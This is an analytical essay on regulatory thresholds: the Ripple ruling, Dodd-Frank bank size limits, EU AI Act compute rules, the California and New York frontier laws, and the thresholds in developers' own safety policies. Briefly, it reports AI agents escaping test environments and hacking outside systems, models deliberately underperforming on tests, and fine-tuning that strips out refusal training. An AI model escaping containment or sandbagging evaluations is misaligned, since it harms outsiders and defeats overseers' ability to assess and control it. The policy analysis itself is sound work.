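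In July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres declined to classify the XRP token. The judge wrote that XRP "is not in and of itself" an investment contract (quoted in Levi, Michael and colleagues, 2023). The court therefore had to examine the circumstances of each of the three kinds of sale listed in CCH (2023).

| How Ripple distributed XRP | Amount | Security? |
|---|---|---|
| Written contracts with institutions such as hedge funds | $728 million | Yes |
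| Sales on exchanges to anonymous buyers | About $757 million | No |
| Transfers to employees and others in return for services | $609 million | No |

The institutions knew that their money went to Ripple and could expect the company to use it to raise the token's value. On an exchange, buyers could not tell whether they were buying from Ripple or from a stranger. Fortune (2023) quotes the judge as saying that "the vast majority" of them did not invest in Ripple at all. According to Patterson Belknap's *SEC v. Ripple Labs*, the judge also reasoned that less sophisticated buyers had probably not seen Ripple's promotional material, and did not expect them to piece together the link between the company's efforts and the token's price.

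The Ripple ruling gave the protection of securities law to hedge funds but not to small buyers, which is odd because that law exists largely to protect people who know less than the seller. The ruling can be defended on the wording of the test, which depends on what buyers were led to expect, because someone who has never heard of Ripple can't be relying on it. But Ripple still received the money from its own exchange sales. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC v. Ripple Labs* calls the ruling a notable departure from the SEC's earlier wins over the token issuers LBRY, Kik and Telegram. Within three weeks, another judge in the same courthouse, Jed Rakoff, rejected the distinction between the two groups of buyers in a case against the crypto company Terraform.

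No higher court settled the disagreement in Ripple's case. In August 2024, Judge Torres ordered the company to pay $125 million and barred it from further violations. Both sides appealed. In 2025, under new leadership, the SEC agreed with Ripple to reduce the penalty to $50 million and lift the ban, but Torres refused to change the judgment. The parties dropped their appeals that August, leaving both the penalty and the 2023 ruling in place.

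Congress has taken up the same question. The House passed the CLARITY Act in July 2025, and the Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own market-structure bill in January 2026. The House bill separates a token from the deal through which its issuer raises money. The SEC would keep authority over the fundraising, and the CFTC would supervise trading in tokens that count as "digital commodities". This is close to the line Judge Torres drew, but a statute would let firms see it in advance. The bill would also create a new boundary to dispute, because issuers would gain from having their tokens qualify as commodities as early as possible.

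The AI Act also sorts some systems, such as emotion recognition, by context. The Ripple case shows that sorting by context can leave the least informed people with the least protection, unless legislators consider who falls into each category.

### Banks that stop growing at $10 billion

Dodd-Frank used size thresholds as well as named lists. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports that banks with more than $10 billion in assets faced examinations by the consumer protection bureau, a cap on the fees they charged shops for card payments, and annual stress tests. More rules applied at $50 billion.

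Banks responded by staying below the size thresholds. In *Watch What They Do*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao estimated the cost of the rules from the number of banks clustered just below each threshold, reasoning that a bank gives up profitable growth only if crossing the threshold would cost it more. They put the cost at 0.41% of annual profits at $10 billion and a further 0.11% at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion of assets, that came to $4.16 million a year, or the salaries of 52 compliance officers. A later version, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), describes these costs as substantial but significantly lower than banks' own estimates.

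The clusters of banks just below the Dodd-Frank size thresholds were probably not a coincidence. Columbia Business School's *Avoiding Future Bank Collapse* reports that they did not appear before Dodd-Frank, or at round numbers with no legal meaning, such as $20 billion. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) reports that banks just below the thresholds also increased their loans more slowly. Many banks that crossed the $10 billion threshold did so through an acquisition, which makes sense if the fixed costs of the new rules are easier to bear for a bank well above it.

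When firms stay small to avoid stricter rules, they can hurt the people a law is meant to help. A 1995 reform of the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in poorer areas, set stricter evaluations for banks with more than $250 million of assets. Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, found that banks clustered just below that threshold and rejected more loan applications in the poorer areas, and that other lenders did not make up for the lost lending.

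Dividing one large increase in duties into several smaller ones somewhat reduces clustering below thresholds. In 2019, US regulators replaced the $50 billion asset threshold for banks with a series of higher thresholds that each added fewer duties. Fewer banks then clustered just below $50 billion, but new clusters appeared below $100 billion and $250 billion.

### How far the pattern carries over to AI

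In the conduit and swap cases, lawyers changed the form of a contract but left its economic effect nearly intact, much as an AI provider can reword a product's stated purpose. Regulators contributed to both outcomes, since they approved the lighter treatment of conduits in 2004 and the CFTC tolerated the switch to futures. Firms' ingenuity therefore does not explain every badly drawn boundary. In AI regulation, the European Commission's example of the sole trader scored on business data could remove as many systems from a category as any provider's rewording.

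Other parts of the financial pattern probably don't apply to AI. Goodhart's cycle depends on investors fleeing to the protected side in a panic, but employers are unlikely to rush from exempt recruitment software to software classed as high-risk. The 2009 report also recommends tightening rules mainly during booms, which has no obvious equivalent in AI regulation.

The largest difference between finance and AI regulation is measurement. Capital and the losses it absorbs are both amounts of money, so a supervisor who thinks a bank has understated its risk can require another $7 million. If recruitment software unfairly rejects 200 applicants, no reserve held by the provider covers the harm, and the authority mostly has to choose between one set of duties and another. Researchers were able to find the clusters below $10 billion because banks report their assets in dollars every quarter. "Material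 influence" has no comparable measure, so providers could cluster just below that threshold without anyone noticing.

An exact capital requirement can still misstate risk, however. Before the eurozone debt crisis, European banks needed no capital against government bonds, because the rules wrongly gave those bonds a risk weight of zero. Finance has the advantage that such errors eventually appear as losses in somebody's accounts, often the bank's own. The provider of an unfair AI recruitment tool may never lose anything, because the tool harms people applying for jobs with the provider's customers.

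## Compute thresholds for frontier models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Engineers call the total a model's training compute. The threshold is exact, but people can still disagree about which operations count toward the total and how well it indicates what a model can do.

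### How a model enters the systemic-risk tier

Under Article 51, a model is in the tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and compute is only evidence of them. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this standard as deliberately broad, because the most advanced models keep changing.

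The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that systemic-risk models cannot use the Act's exemptions for open-source releases. The systemic-risk tier applies to the model, and an assistant built on that model may separately count as a high-risk system.

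A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The deadline can therefore expire before training ends. According to Recital 112, developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they know early how much they will use.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. For example, a company that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model might show that the model performs far below the leading ones. The provider has to make the case, and if the Commission rejects it, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier.

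The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria without weighting them. They include the model's size, training data, compute, test results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, or go to court, as MetLife did when US regulators designated it as systemically important.

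The European Union's Omnibus of July 2026 changed none of this and kept the Commission's power to adjust the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act.

### Estimating the total

The standard estimate for a large language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words the model reads. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

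Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is well above it. At this token count, a model reaches the threshold at roughly 111 billion parameters.

A model with more parameters does not always need more compute, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A 400-billion-parameter model that uses 40 billion per token needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, fewer than the 70-billion-parameter model.

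A regulator who knows how many chips a company rented, and for how long, can tell whether its reported training compute is plausible. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, together do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

### What belongs in the total

Under Recital 111, training compute includes the computation used for anything meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July include an annex on training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

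Counting rules matter most for models near the threshold. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model is trained partly on 5 trillion tokens of synthetic text written by the developer's 400-billion-parameter model. Writing a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for prediction, so producing the synthetic text took 2 × (400 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²), or 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

| What the total includes | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
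|---|---|---|
| The training run | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Plus writing the synthetic text | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Yes, just |
| Plus training the model that wrote it | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The recital supports the second row. The third is harder to justify from the recital's wording, although much of the smaller model's ability may come from the larger one. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and passing on abilities this way costs much less than creating them. If the teacher's training doesn't count, a developer can put most of the computation into a model it never releases and sell a student that falls below the threshold. If it does count, a small company that learns from a rival's model might need to know how much computation went into that model, which only the rival knows.

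A model may pass the threshold only after its release. For example, a developer might release a model after 9 × 10²⁴ operations and use another 2 × 10²⁴ to improve it over the following year. Recital 111 refers to work "prior to deployment", but Article 51(2) refers to the cumulative computation used for training and sets no cut-off date. The article prevails over the recital, so the model should enter the tier when its total passes 10²⁵.

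Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced similar choices when they tried to define which computing an agreement to slow AI progress should restrict. They wanted a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their activities to escape it. They note that counting everything a company does would be simplest, but they chose a narrower definition so that companies could still spend freely on safety research. They still preferred to count too much rather than too little. Applied to the AI Act, that preference would favour at least the second row.

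### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. Under Recital 97, this can produce a new model, but Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* notes that the recital does not set conditions for when the company that modified the model becomes a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this depends on whether the modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

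Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below that threshold. A hospital group that trains the 400-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of medical text would use 2.4 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the original total. It would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. The rule therefore exempts nearly every business that adapts a model, which seems to be its purpose.

The Commission's compute measure can miss dangerous modifications that use little compute. Developers train their models to refuse requests such as instructions for making a weapon, and a short round of fine-tuning can undo much of that training. The Commission's measure would treat this as a small change, even though the model's systemic risk may have changed a great deal. The Technology's Legal Edge article reports that the Commission assesses significance case by case, so an authority could still act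 against a small modification. But a company that relied on the one-third compute threshold could reasonably argue that it had no warning.

The guidelines use a third number, 10²³, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The working paper had suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The tenfold increase from draft to final version shows how much these figures depend on judgement.

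### Why compute and capability come apart

Better methods let developers get more from the same computation. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1 on a well-known mathematics competition. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, and it beat OpenAI's o1-mini on the same competition.

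R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning does a hundred times as much computation as it would for a 500-token answer, and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. This computation is not training compute, so a customer can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer, or by running many copies at once, without moving it closer to the threshold.

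Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years it studied as in the previous two. The speedup began in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The timing doesn't prove that these developments caused the speedup. Reinforcement learning also counts as training, so the compute threshold misses only part of this change.

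Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes how better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. More models below the 10²⁵ threshold therefore become as capable as those legislators had in mind when they chose it. Meanwhile, older models above the threshold fall behind the leaders. The Act's definition compares models with the most advanced ones, and Technology's Legal Edge emphasises the Commission's leeway in making that comparison, so a provider might win a rebuttal in 2027 that it would have lost in 2024. Winning would not show that the model had become safer, since its capabilities would be unchanged.

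### The case for a first filter

Compute is still useful, though these are good reasons not to rely on it alone. A regulator needs a way to decide which models to examine, and compute has the unusual advantage of being known before the model exists. Tests of dangerous abilities come later, cost more and depend on the skill of the testers. A developer can also make a model do badly on a test more easily than it can hide a month's use of 10,000 chips.

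Compute thresholds also exempt small companies. Developers know when they exceed 10²⁵ operations, and a firm that can pay for that much compute can probably afford a safety evaluation.

Developers could stay just below the threshold, as American banks did at $10 billion of assets. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would lose little by cutting it to 9.9 × 10²⁴. The leading developers are less able to do this because they would have to give up most of their training compute. Staying below the threshold is therefore most attractive to companies somewhat behind the frontier, and the Commission can designate their models if they turn out to be dangerous.

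A compute threshold works tolerably well as a filter if it decides only which models get a closer look. The EU comes fairly close to this by letting providers rebut the presumption for models above the threshold and letting the Commission designate models below it. However, a model above the threshold is subject to the full duties unless its provider's rebuttal succeeds. To designate a smaller model, the Commission must notice that it is capable and collect enough evidence to defend the decision. If it rarely does so, the compute presumption will in practice be the only test.

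### Thresholds in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both set compute thresholds ten times higher than the EU's.

| | EU systemic-risk tier | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Operations counted | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
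| Company size | No test | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| Can the developer rebut? | Yes | No | No |
| Can a regulator add a smaller model? | Yes | No | No |

A 400-billion-parameter model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations falls in the EU's strictest model tier but outside both US state laws. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion active parameters to reach the state threshold.

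The revenue test makes the state laws easier on startups, but it measures a company's ability to pay rather than its model's capabilities. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the requirement in SB 53 to publish a safety framework, although it would have to publish a report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents.

California's SB 53 expressly counts toward its compute threshold any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that a developer makes to an earlier model, but its definition does not mention distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

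California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and a crude threshold does less harm when the duties it triggers are light.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to enact such a law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, lists which companies should be subject to these policies among the choices California still has to make.

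### Internal testing and the research exemption

On some readings of the EU's AI Act, a model above every threshold is still outside the law while its developer is testing it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026) wrote that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers responded that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report on 4 December, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

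Article 2(8), which the Omnibus left unchanged, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a developer uses for research before release. On the plain wording, a company that tests an unreleased model in its own laboratory has a strong case for exemption.

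One of the Commission's several possible answers is that Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers has reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition does not fit well when the test was meant to stay inside a laboratory or simulation and the agent got out.

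A better argument that the Act applies before a model's release is based on Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to address risks that may stem from "the development" of those models as well as from their sale and use. The duty to notify can also begin during training. Neither rule would make much sense if the Act applied only from release. Under Recital 97, systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, though a recital cannot override an exclusion in an article.

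The outcome may depend on which model the company was testing. The exemption ends once a model is on the market, and in its July 2025 guidelines the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. The company could not easily call the model unreleased if the agent ran on an improved version of one already on sale, but its position would be much stronger if the agent ran on a model from an entirely new training run. The argument about internal use in *AI Behind Closed Doors* could also defeat the exemption. It would probably cover an agent that was already writing the company's software, but not one that the company was only testing.

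The exemption makes sense for experiments whose effects stay inside the laboratory. Developers need to find out what a model can do before they can comply with any rules, and a law that penalised testing would encourage them to test less. This reasoning is much weaker when the experiments harm outsiders who never agreed to take part.

A compute threshold can pick out the right company but achieves little if the duties attached to it don't cover what goes wrong. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI case, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. As enacted, SB 53 makes loss of control over a model a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had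 opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the hack.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he wanted it to be a shared metric for industry-wide limits. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the limits would be based only partly on perplexity.

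Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric average is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

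Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also want safeguards before each step up. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, took the proposal to mean that "there are no limits". That is a fair description if developers can move each limit when it suits them, but less fair if somebody else decides whether the safeguards are good enough, because the limits would then work like the tiers of any other safety law.

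Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. It reflects improvements from more efficient training, which compute misses because it stays the same or falls. But perplexity measures only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, estimates that it misses at least half of what matters.

OpenAI's own figures support this objection. They show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit based on perplexity would have detected hardly any of that progress. But OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly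 an artefact of measurement. Since GPT-5.3, pre-training has been improving quickly again.

Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 50. One divides the passage into 25 tokens, for a loss of 2 per token and a perplexity of about 7.4. The other uses 20 longer tokens, for a loss of 2.5 per token and a perplexity of about 12.2. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen.

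Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing its own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but argues that a limit based on it would leave out much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

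The most serious problem with measuring how well a model predicts test text is that a company that reached the limit could stop pre-training and spend the rest of its computing power on reinforcement learning, where the measure would not register any gains. A compute threshold that counts all training is harder to evade this way. The measure is also easier to game than it may seem. A company near the limit would want its model to predict the test text badly, so it could leave similar text out of the training data and lose little of the ability it cared about.

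Perplexity and compute miss different things, which is an argument for using them together. The Commission could combine them without a new law, since Article 51(3) lets it add benchmarks and indicators to the systemic-risk test by delegated act. It would first need to know what level of loss corresponds to a dangerous ability, and nobody has shown how to determine this in advance.

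## Risk levels that developers assign to their own models

Training compute and perplexity only indirectly indicate what a model can do. Frontier developers also sort their models into tiers of their own, based on dangerous abilities, under safety policies they write themselves. The company sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, tests its models for that ability, judges whether a model has reached the threshold, and applies stronger safeguards if it has.

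Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Evaluators cannot safely test this directly, so they use substitutes, such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and must then judge what the results imply. The chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision. For models above the threshold, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model.

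Crossing a threshold used to have a firmer consequence. Under Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold or the required safeguards were in place. A February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The argument is serious, but under the new policy, reaching the highest thresholds changes what the company works on without necessarily requiring it to stop.

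### Three policies compared

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misaligned AI |
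| Threshold for faster AI research | Twice the earlier rate of progress | Top level: a model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | "Substantially accelerating" progress, with no number |
| Main consequence | Planned safeguards and public risk reports | Safeguards before release, and during development at the top level | A reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

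The same model could therefore be above one company's threshold and below another's. A developer that had doubled its rate of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold increase. A model could also reach OpenAI's top level by being a better AI researcher than any human. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, which OpenAI treats as one of its three main categories.

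### How a private policy acquires legal force

California's SB 53, as enacted, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. False statements about compliance count as violations unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The law specifies which topics a framework must cover but mostly leaves the thresholds to the company, so it does more to enforce companies' commitments than to ensure those commitments are strict.

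Providers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models. A provider that signs the code's safety chapter must define risk tiers, explain which risks it will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Although the code is voluntary, the Act's duties are binding, and the AI Office can question whether a company's tiers are adequate as well as whether it followed them.

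A developer that breaks its own safety policy does not automatically break the law. Anthropic says in a footnote to its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and addresses the definition in California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A California prosecutor would have to start from those documents rather than the better-known policy.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

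The best-documented dispute over a developer's own risk tiers concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold for such AI met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company can "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would have had without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it had sustained without such help. For this second test, automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

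Gains in AI progress multiply. If more computing power and better methods each make models three times better in a year, together they make them nine times better. At twice that rate, two years of progress happen in one, and models become 9 × 9, or 81, times better.

Anthropic revised the definition on 8 July 2026. Under the new wording, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The company said it made the change because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, which steady progress does not show. But a developer that depends on AI for most of its progress could now remain below the threshold.

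The revision took effect a week before 15 July, the cut-off date for the models covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August. In the public version, the company reported that the speedup from AI was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two.

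*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. In the 26 October version, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the amended version of 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

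Three days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published two documents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Zinner adds, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

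METR's complaint was therefore mainly about how Anthropic had presented a close judgment. METR had raised a related problem in its review of the February risk report, where it objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research.

On 9 November, in the document accompanying the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to state that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its wording has legal weight that the voluntary policy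 lacks.

### What each party measured

| Source | What it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August risk report | Speedup from AI as of 15 July | Less than 2 in public; 1.97 on one private indicator, by METR's calculation |
| METR's assessment | Improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 |
| Staff polls reported by METR | Employees' own productivity in October | About 12 |
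| 10 November filing | Overall progress and expected future models | Threshold met, no figure |

These results are compatible. The August report and METR's review concern July, METR's main assessment concerns October, and the November filing is based on expectations. Anthropic's later decision therefore doesn't show that its August judgement was wrong.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal benchmark scores, training data and interviews, but METR did not test the unreleased models itself. In its main benchmark analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Deciding whether the company's figure was above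 or below 2 therefore required judgement, because no measurement was precise enough to settle it.

The choice of baseline may also make the later acceleration look larger, because Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025. METR thought factors other than AI played a large part in the initial speedup, but estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup by October 2026.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how the staff's figure of 12 could be consistent with a doubling. If computing power still improves models threefold a year, better methods must contribute 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3) to reach an 81-fold gain, so they must advance three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour,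 so researchers must work about nine times as fast. Cotra allows a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. The match with the polls may be partly luck, since staff voted informally with emoji and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and the company announced it four days later.

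### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but little of the evidence for the 80% estimate, even though the threshold depends on whether AI is causing the acceleration. They also cannot see the forecasts for future models that the November decision rests on. Anthropic did not name those models or say how much acceleration it expected or when. Even the benchmark trend depends on private information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump followed by the old rate of progress.

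Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up AI research. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is sound, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that the threshold is meant to control. But the secrecy also protects a commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell how much of the secrecy is needed for safety. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

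The terms of access also vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic allowed the review to be published without redactions.

The November decision may not require more outside review for now. Anthropic's policy requires such review only when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold. But the company based its decision on future models and has said that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic has met the threshold but none of its models has. Anthropic should say whether its next report will get a full review, because the acceleration is the reason for a review, regardless of which model causes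 it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also request a review.

### Biology thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers helping people with basic training produce known kinds of weapons. The higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

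In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

The higher threshold is particularly hard to test. Evaluators would have to compare a team using the model with the same team helped by a rare specialist, over a whole weapons project that nobody should carry out. They can test separate steps, such as planning an experiment, but a model that does well on each step may still fail to combine them. A new version might also complete an essential step that the previous one failed, which would matter a great deal even if its average score changed only slightly.

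Choosing the right tier also does not guarantee that the safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's document, describes a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months in the filters for the lower biology threshold. Anthropic revised its risk rating after finding the gap, though the rating remained "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for disclosing alarming information when it did not have to.

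### Precautionary classification and the OpenAI complaint

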